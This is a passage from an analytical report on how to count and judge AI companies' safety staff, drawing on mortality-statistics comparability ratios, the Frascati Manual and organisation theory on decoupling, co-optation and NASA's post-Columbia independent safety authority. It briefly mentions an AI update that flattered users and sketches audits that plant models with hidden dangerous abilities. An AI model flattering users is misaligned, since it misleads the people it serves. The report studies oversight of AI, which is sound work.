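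A link factor can drift over time, as the one for Alzheimer's disease did. Death certificates that mentioned "Alzheimer's-type dementia" were classified as presenile dementia under the ninth revision but as Alzheimer's disease under the tenth. Doctors were using such terms more often each year, so the link factor rose from 1.55 on 1996 data to at least 1.69 on 1998 data. Anderson and colleagues thought it could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999. Applying the 1996 factor to the 22,725 Alzheimer's deaths of 1998 gives about 35,300, roughly 3,100 fewer than the later factor. A link factor for safety staff would drift in the same way if a company gradually moved safety work out of its dedicated teams.

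A ratio close to 1 can also hide large movements in both directions. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, although many deaths moved into the category, mostly from pneumonia, and others moved out, for example to HIV. Similarly, a company might have ten safety team members doing other work and ten engineers elsewhere working full time on safety. The team count and the task count would match but include different people.

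Leaving out cases that are hard to classify can also bias a ratio. The coding software rejected about 20% of the 1996 records, more than 450,000, and staff had coded only 13,703 of these by hand in time for the study. Anderson and colleagues thought that omitting the rest was unlikely to bias the results seriously, except perhaps for some causes of death. A company that left its hard cases out of a double count would run a greater risk, because they would include people whose work makes a model both safer and more useful, such as many in post-training.

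The CDC, the US public health agency, warns that the ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups, because the mix of causes differs between groups. Similarly, the example company's factor of 1.3 might be wrong for any one of its departments, and there is even less reason to apply it to another company.

Some users put a margin of error around a linked figure. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* does this for the state's deaths from septicaemia, a blood infection. The linked figure for 1998 was 379, with a 95% range of about 375 to 383. The actual number in 1999 was 376, within that range, so the department concluded that there had been no substantial change. The margin comes from the standard error of the ratio and does not allow for drift, which is probably the greater danger in a count of safety staff.

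The analogy with causes of death is imperfect because a reorganisation can change the work as well as the classification. The people in the study had already died, so coding their deaths twice measured only the effect of the new classification. When the example company merged its second team into the product department, its team count fell by 50 partly because of the new structure, but ten people also stopped doing safety work and 30 cut their hours. A double count alone can't separate these effects, so the company also has to trace what people did after the move.

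AI companies also reorganise far more often than the United States adopts a new ICD revision. The country used the ninth revision for 20 years and took seven to prepare for the tenth. *Implementation of ICD 11 for Mortality Reporting in the US* (Anderson, 2023) lists another comparability study among the tasks for the next switch. In contrast, OpenAI put its safety teams under a new executive and, by one account, disbanded another team within the same month. An analyst who needed a new link factor for every such change would soon be multiplying several uncertain ratios together.

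### How official statistics count part-time researchers

The *Frascati Manual* is the closest model for the task count, because it covers how to count the many people who do research for only part of their working time. It recommends collecting both headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTE). Counting only people whose main job is research would understate the effort, and counting everyone who spends any time on it would overstate it.

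The OECD measures full-time equivalents (FTE) over a period, usually a year, and nobody can count as more than one. Someone who spends 40% of their time on research but works for only half the year counts as 0.2.

Several of its other rules would suit safety staff with little change:

- People count by the tasks they do, not by their job titles, so a "safety researcher" who now builds product features would not count.
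- Support staff count only if they serve the research directly. An accountant who works for one research team counts, but the company's general accounts department does not.
- Outside contributors, such as consultants, appear separately from employees. This would help with outside testers, who may do a lot of safety work without being on the payroll.
- Headcounts should refer to the same date each year, because adding up everyone who took part during a year can count people twice.

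The manual also leaves out people who spend less than a tenth of their time on research, or about 20 working days a year. If every occasional contributor in the worked example fell below that limit, the contributor count would be 100 in both years, and the company's 8% rise in contributors would disappear. In year 2, those 100 would be the 50 people on the first team and the 50 former members of the second who still did some safety work.

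A task count for a whole year can also hide a recent merger. Suppose the second team moved halfway through year 2 and the first team had 50 people throughout. The second team would add 30 FTE to the annual count for the first half of the year and 17.5 for the second, bringing the company's total to 97.5. Its task count at the end of the year would be 85. Readers who saw only annual figures would not see the full fall until the next year's figure, so the company should specify whether its figure is for a date or a whole year.

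The manual can't be used to decide what counts as safety work. A count of research staff would mix safety with other work and leave some safety work out, as Anthropic's research and development expense does. The limit of one FTE per person stops a company from counting anyone twice, but it doesn't determine how to classify an hour of work that serves safety and sales equally. A company would need its own rule for such hours and would have to use the same rule every year.

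### What a company would have to disclose

For a usable series, a company would have to publish at least:

- its definition of safety work, with its treatment of doubtful cases and the smallest share of time that counts;
- its team count, task count, contributor count and total staff on the same date each year;
- the date of each reorganisation that affects safety staff, how many people moved, and how many of them still work on safety full time, part time or not at all, with the average share of time for those who work part time;
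- figures for one date on both the old and the new basis whenever it changes its definition or the structure it uses for counting.

A company should recast its counts for earlier years if its records allow, and say so if they don't. A company without time records could use managers' estimates if it labels them as such. The *Frascati Manual* also accepts estimates when direct collection is impossible.

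If the example company publishes only one more fact, it should say that 20 members of the second team now work on safety full time, 30 work on it half time and ten no longer work on it. An outsider who already knew the size of the first team could then replace the range of 50 to 110 with 85. These numbers don't reveal what anyone is researching, so protecting trade secrets would be a poor reason to withhold them.

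A company that publishes these figures could still choose a generous definition, but readers could see when the definition changed and how much of any increase came from the change. An auditor could also check a sample of staff against the company's stated rule, which is hard to do if the company publishes only a total.

### Why staff counts measure less as AI agents do more

Even a well-kept headcount series would become a poorer measure of safety work as AI agents do more of the research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices OpenAI charges developers, had recently been doubling roughly every month. That figure measures spending, which may grow faster than useful work, and does not separate safety research from other research.

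A task count in FTE includes only people's hours. Suppose an engineer spends an hour a week setting AI agents to test a model for dangerous behaviour. That is 52 hours a year, about 3% of a 1,750-hour working year, so the *Frascati Manual* would leave the engineer out, even though the agents could run for thousands of hours.

A company could also reduce safety's share of its research without moving or dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 85 FTE on safety and 500 on other research, so safety makes up 14.5% of the human effort. If agents add the work of two people for each safety researcher and eight for each other researcher, the totals become equivalent to 255 and 4,500 people, and safety's share falls to 5.4%. A link factor based on staff records wouldn't show this drop, because the staff haven't changed.

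Companies would therefore also need to publish the share of their computing budget, including what they spend on running AI agents, that goes to safety work. As with staff time, projects that serve both safety and other purposes would be hard to classify, and companies would need to report the share under both the old and new definitions whenever the definition changed.

Staff counts would still help show how many people are available to check the agents' output. If 85 people check that output and it doubles in a month, each person has twice as much to check by the end of the month, unless they check a smaller share or leave some of the checking to other agents.

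## Organisation theory on absorbed and separated oversight teams

A headcount can show how much time a company gives to safety work, but not whether anyone acts on the results. Sociologists have studied that problem since the 1940s in public agencies, schools, personnel offices and boardrooms. They have asked what happens to people who are supposed to restrain an organisation once they become part of it, and why organisations set up departments that change so little.

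### Co-optation at the Tennessee Valley Authority

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about the Tennessee Valley Authority, an agency that Congress set up in 1933 to build dams and develop a poor region of the American South. The agency had powerful local opponents, and it won support by handing much of its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges, which had close ties to a lobby for better-off farmers.

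Selznick called this co-optation, in which an organisation brings new people into its leadership or policy-making to ward off a threat to its stability or survival. Newcomers who are formally co-opted get a public role and share the responsibility but have little control, while those who are informally co-opted get real influence, often without a title. The farm interests were informally co-opted, and they used their influence to change the agency. It sided with them against a rival federal programme for poor farmers and cut back its plans for public ownership of the land around its reservoirs.

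Absorption can therefore change either the absorbed team or the team it joins. When OpenAI moved the Model Behavior team into post-training, the team's researchers might have adopted product goals, or they might have persuaded their new colleagues to give less weight to users' approval. Time records could reveal a shift toward product goals if the researchers began to spend their days on features, but seeing a change in the weight given to users' approval would require inspecting the training itself.

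Selznick studied a single agency, and the farm colleges in his study had their own money, members and allies in Congress. A safety team has none of these, and the company it is supposed to restrain pays its salaries. Its members' main leverage is the ability to resign and say why, which they can use only once. His theory fits better when a company hires its outside critics, who already have a reputation that the company would like to benefit from.

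### Departments that outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations create many of their departments because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Safety departments are among their examples. Once the public and the law took safety seriously, they wrote, an organisation without safety rules and a safety department risked a charge of negligence. No Smoking signs helped to avert the charge "regardless of their enforcement".

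Such expectations are general and don't fit many of the particular cases that come up in daily work. An organisation that enforced every rule it had adopted for appearances would work badly, but it would lose support if it dropped them. Meyer and Rowan thought that most organisations avoid this choice by decoupling, which means letting the work diverge from the formal structure. They keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals, and avoid measuring results. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure. Outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies go along with this because trusting credentials is easier than inspecting the work.

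Meyer and Rowan wrote that staff in decoupled organisations who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. They did not use "decoupling" to mean fraud, though people often use it as a polite word for that. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, and they tested none of these ideas. Their article ends with proposals for research, and the idea of decoupling came from their earlier work on schools.

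One of their propositions is that an organisation will try to minimise inspection and evaluation of a department that exists mainly for appearances. Meta's evaluation report of more than 100 pages on Muse Spark 1.1 is some evidence against the idea that its safety staff exist mainly for appearances, although Meta chose the tests. Most companies do not disclose how often a safety review has delayed a launch, which fits the proposition better.

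Brunsson (1986) added a reason to keep such departments separate. Organisations face contradictory demands and respond by setting up conflicting subunits, so that each audience finds something it likes. Their talk, decisions and products then need not match. An AI company that promises investors growth and promises governments caution could do this with a product department and a safety department that rarely meet. A merger makes conflicts between the two harder to avoid, though the executive in charge may still settle them badly. After OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research in July 2026, one executive had to settle conflicts that two departments could previously have left unsettled.

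### Symbolic compliance with vague laws

Lauren Edelman's 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a survey of 346 organisations to study how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. As Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024) summarises it, the law was ambiguous, dealt with procedures and had weak enforcement, so employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant. They created offices, job titles and complaint procedures as visible signs of good faith. When one employer's solution survived a legal challenge, others copied it.

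These structures could spread fast. Edelman's earlier *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* cites a survey in which about a third of companies with 100 or more employees had a formal complaint procedure for non-union staff in 1984, up from between 10% and 15% five years earlier.

In *When Organizations Rule*, Edelman and several colleagues later found that courts had come to accept employers' own idea of compliance. They analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of a grievance procedure or an anti-harassment policy that an employer had not discriminated, especially when the plaintiff lacked clout. Some of those procedures may have worked, but a judge can't tell which ones just by checking that they exist.

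The laws on frontier AI are much like that one. California requires a large developer to describe its "internal governance practices" without specifying what good ones are, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for "adequate staffing" without giving a number. On Edelman's theory, companies should respond by creating offices and titles that match the wording, and these should start to look alike across companies. The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could then repeat the judges' mistake if auditors only confirm that a company has a senior safety officer. Auditors would avoid it by asking how many times the officer objected to a launch and what happened next.

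### Share buybacks that companies announced and did not carry out

Decoupling is hard to measure because a researcher needs to know both what an organisation promised and what it did. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied share buybacks, where both are numbers. In a buyback, a company's board approves a plan to buy a stated number of the company's own shares from investors. The share price usually rises when the plan is announced. But the plan doesn't set a date for the purchases, and managers can buy only a few of the shares, or none.

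Westphal and Zajac followed 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. The companies adopted 544 share buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year of a plan, companies bought on average only 9% of the shares they could still have bought under it.

They expected companies to carry out less of a plan when the chief executive had more power over the board. They measured this power by combining how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned. They also expected companies to learn from one another through directors who sat on several boards.

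The results supported both ideas. A chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average lowered the share of the plan carried out in a year by about 0.4 percentage points. The share was 2 points lower, more than a fifth of the average, if companies that shared a director with the company had bought none of their planned shares instead of all of them. That effect rose to about 3.5 points where the chief executive was also more powerful. A company may have honest reasons not to buy, such as a shortage of cash. The researchers controlled for cash flow, debt, size and share performance, but such controls cannot cover every honest reason.

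Two of their earlier studies looked at long-term incentive plans, which are supposed to tie executives' pay to shareholders' interests. More than half the companies that adopted such a plan never granted anything under it. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) found that early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while later ones may have adopted them because such plans had become respectable. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), which covers more than 400 companies over ten years, they found that share prices rose even when companies didn't use the plans they adopted. The unused plans also prevented other reforms that would have weakened the chief executive's control.

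The nearest equivalents in AI safety are numerical promises, such as OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power or Google's of 200 ethics researchers. Neither company has published how much it delivered. OpenAI's case meets the theory's conditions, since most insiders said the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power was worst in the months after Sam Altman defeated the board. But one company isn't enough to confirm a pattern detected across 412 companies.

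### Two kinds of decoupling

An oversight team can also fail even when everyone follows the policy. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) distinguished two kinds of decoupling that earlier writers had treated as one. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries out the policy, but the work doesn't achieve its purpose. They thought the second kind was becoming more common and more important, because pressure for accountability had made it harder to ignore a policy altogether.

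Means–ends decoupling is most likely where practices, causes and results are hard to understand and chart. Wijen (2014) reached this conclusion in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* about voluntary sustainability standards, whose users often comply without achieving much for the environment. AI safety meets all of these conditions, at least for the most severe risks. For example, a company that has never had a catastrophe can't easily tell whether its tests prevented one.

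The two kinds of failure need different evidence. Suppose a company's policy is that a team tests whether each new model can help someone build weapons, and that a dangerous result stops the release. The company releases 20 models in a year, and an auditor can see the test log and the release decisions. The auditor also slips ten models with a hidden dangerous ability into the queue.

- If the log shows completed tests for only eight of the 20 models, the company isn't carrying out its policy.
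- If the log shows all 20 but the team catches only two of the ten planted models, it is carrying out the policy and the tests don't work.
- If the team catches nine and managers approve six of those for release anyway, the tests work and the managers are breaking the policy.

The safety headcount could be the same in all three cases. More staff might help in the first case. In the second, the company needs better tests, and in the third, someone has to be able to overrule the managers.

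The type of failure can depend on what a company has promised. When OpenAI released a sycophantic update in April 2025, no rule required anyone to act on the Model Behavior team's doubts, so the team's check could not serve its purpose. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such problems. If it ignored the same warning today, it would be failing to carry out its own policy.

Bromley and Powell also listed three consequences of means–ends decoupling: internal structures become more complex, resources drift away from the organisation's core goals, and the organisation is in a state of "perpetual reform". Perpetual reform sounds like the recent history of AI safety teams. A company that can't tell which structure works may keep trying new ones in good faith. But AI companies also reorganise their other teams. Meta restructured its AI staff several times in 2025 without any sign that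 safety was the reason, so frequent changes to safety teams are weak evidence for this theory.

Decoupling is not always deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies that faced the same pressures. Where nobody coordinated the response across the company, some managers decoupled on purpose, while in other cases the gap between policy and practice emerged without a plan. An outsider who finds that a company has stopped following a safety practice should therefore be slow to assume that somebody decided to stop.

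### What AI ethics staff told interviewers

Three interview studies have examined people who do this kind of work in technology companies. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people in Silicon Valley whose job includes handling ethical problems. They found that companies fitted ethics into existing habits of thought: a belief that talented engineers can judge such matters for themselves, a preference for technical fixes such as checklists and tools, and an assumption that ethics has to stay within what the market will bear. The ethics owners risked creating procedures that their companies could follow without changing a product, which is close to means–ends decoupling.

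Rakova and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Most described reactive work, with their companies acting after bad publicity or when a regulator took an interest. Many did this work on top of their official jobs, with no measure of success that would help them win a promotion. The interviewees hoped for organisations that looked for problems in advance and rewarded people for finding them.

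Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, come closest to the subject of merged teams. They interviewed 25 people who were tasked with bringing ethics into product development, and concluded that policies, practices and outcomes were decoupled. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and ethics was hard to express in the metrics that companies reward. They also named frequent reorganisation as an obstacle. Staff without formal authority rely on knowing whom to ask and having that person's trust, and they can lose both in each reorganisation. Raising a problem then became personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

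A count of people or hours alone doesn't show that last obstacle. A reviewer who moves to a new department may spend as much time on safety as before but get less done for a year, because the product managers who used to return her calls now work for someone else.

All three studies rely on people who do ethics work, and these people have reason to notice obstacles more than successes. Their managers might describe the same events differently. The samples are too small to show how common each problem is, and none of the studies compares the same team before and after a merger. The studies are better at explaining how a team with a good name and a full staff can have little effect.

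### NASA and the case for a separate authority

The best-known official argument for independent oversight comes from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch, 16 days earlier. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests.

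The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, blamed the loss of the shuttle on NASA's organisation as well as on the foam that struck its wing. The shuttle's design requirements did not allow debris to hit it, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which usable images existed. Because the earlier flights had returned safely, managers came to treat the foam as a maintenance problem. Safety staff attended the important meetings during Columbia's flight but mostly kept quiet. The shuttle programme paid for much of their work, so the managers they were supposed to check also decided how much safety work to fund.

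The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and have sole power to grant exceptions to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

NASA already had a safety office at headquarters, created after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, when an earlier commission called for independent oversight. But that office did not control the safety staff inside the shuttle programme. Because having a separate office had not been enough, the board asked for three things: separate funding, the sole power to grant exceptions, and no launch date to meet.

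Few AI safety teams have combined a separate budget, authority that executives cannot override, and a reporting line outside the product divisions. Superalignment's computing power came out of OpenAI's ordinary budget, and OpenAI's leaders can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer can apparently overrule the Director of Alignment and Risk. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI at least reports outside the product divisions.

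The comparison with NASA has limits. The shuttle had detailed engineering requirements, so everyone could see when a manager was asking for an exception. AI companies write and revise their own thresholds, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it stopped tracking persuasion. An authority that controls exceptions to a safety framework would have little power unless it also controlled changes to the framework.

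### The case for embedding

People who want safety staff inside research and product teams usually argue first from timing, because many of a model's behaviours come from choices made during training. If a flaw takes a day to fix while the team is designing the training and a month afterwards, a colleague who raises it early will meet much less resistance than a reviewer who raises it the week before launch.

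Another reason is that testers who work beside the developers know which versions of the model are unusual and which results look suspiciously good. Members of Google's responsibility team feared losing this knowledge in the 2026 move.

A separate oversight team can also be easy to ignore. Google's product groups could go ahead without an ethics review, and employees said Microsoft launched Bing Image Creator without the changes its ethics team had proposed. A developer is less likely to ignore someone who attends the same planning meetings and can fix the code.

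Supporters of separate teams can accept all these points, because the points concern where people work, and the Columbia board was mostly concerned with who paid them and who could overrule them. NASA ended up with engineers who worked close to the projects but had funding and a chain of command outside them. It had first given the new technical authority to a small group of central engineers, then within a few years spread it among engineers at its centres.

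An AI company could copy that arrangement by letting testers sit with the developers while a separate executive sets the testers' pay, controls their computing budget and hears their objections. The testers would then lose little independence by being embedded. The objection to most real mergers is that they also change the staff's reporting line, so the manager responsible for the launch date writes their performance reviews.

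### Whether a company would close a team that was only for show

According to Meyer and Rowan's classic theory, an organisation that lacks an expected department is open to charges of negligence from its own staff, outsiders and the state, and such charges can be expensive. A department that exists for show costs little and protects the organisation, so a sensible company would keep it. This counts against the view, common among critics, that closing a safety team proves the company never took it seriously. OpenAI's closure of Superalignment brought it weeks of bad publicity and a letter from five senators, so closing the team was a poor decision if it had existed only for show.

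One of several possible explanations for a closure is that the team was expensive because it did real work. Superalignment asked for scarce chips, which a team that existed only for show would have had no reason to do.

Outside expectations may also have changed. In 2023 a company could demonstrate good faith by announcing a safety team. By 2026 companies were expected to have a framework under California law and the EU's Code, and they published frameworks, appointed responsible executives and set up committees. A company that had kept a team for show could close it once it had these better ways to demonstrate good faith. Edelman's finding that employers copied whatever had stood up to legal challenge suggests this explanation.

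Studies of share prices found that investors rewarded incentive plans when companies announced them, whether or not the companies used them. If the same is true of safety teams, a company gets most of the credit when it announces the team and can later let the team shrink or close, as long as few people notice. Companies would then publicise new teams but not closures, and some cases fit this pattern. OpenAI announced Superalignment in a public post, but reporters broke the news that it had closed Mission Alignment. Microsoft and Meta also confirmed their closures only after journalists had the story. However, Google's chief executive published his note about the 2024 merger. Most companies would also rather announce an opening than a closure of any kind, so the pattern may not be specific to safety teams.

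### What could make a merger believable

Companies nearly always explain a merger as a way to bring safety staff closer to something, and Google has given this explanation for moves in opposite directions. The explanation may be sincere, but outsiders can't use it to tell a good merger from a bad one.

Suppose an outsider thinks a merger is equally likely to have strengthened or weakened safety work. If 90% of companies would say they were moving staff "closer to the models" in either case, hearing it leaves the odds even. Suppose also that 40% of the companies that had strengthened safety work would delay a release within a year because of the merged staff's findings, compared with 10% of the others. A delay would then raise the chance that the merger had strengthened the work from 50% to 80%. A year without one would lower it only to 40%, since even a strong team may find nothing to object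 to. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why an outsider learns most from things a weakened team would rarely manage to do.

The table lists four explanations for a merger, with evidence for and against each. An outsider would need to get some of that evidence from the company or from former staff.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The team was for show and the company no longer needed it | It had little to do, and its public role passed to a new title or committee | It had used scarce computing power or delayed launches |
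| The team got in the way and the company wanted it weaker | After the move, tests get shorter, objections fail more often and members drift into feature work | Tests stay as long as before, and research managers sometimes lose an argument over a launch |
| The company did not know what worked and was experimenting | It measures what its tests miss and reorganises in response | It reorganises repeatedly without measuring anything |
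| The company wanted safety staff to shape its models | They get models earlier, and training changes because of their advice | They see less of the developers' work, or can't name anything that changed |

More than one explanation can be true of the same merger, since the executives who approve it may want different things. Some explanations can also be checked sooner than others. Former members can provide evidence straight away on whether a team was for show, as Superalignment's did, because that evidence dates from before the merger. Evidence of real influence takes at least one full cycle of training and release to appear. OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model came too soon after the 2026 reorganisation to be credited to the new structure, but it counts against the idea that the company's safety process had become purely ceremonial.
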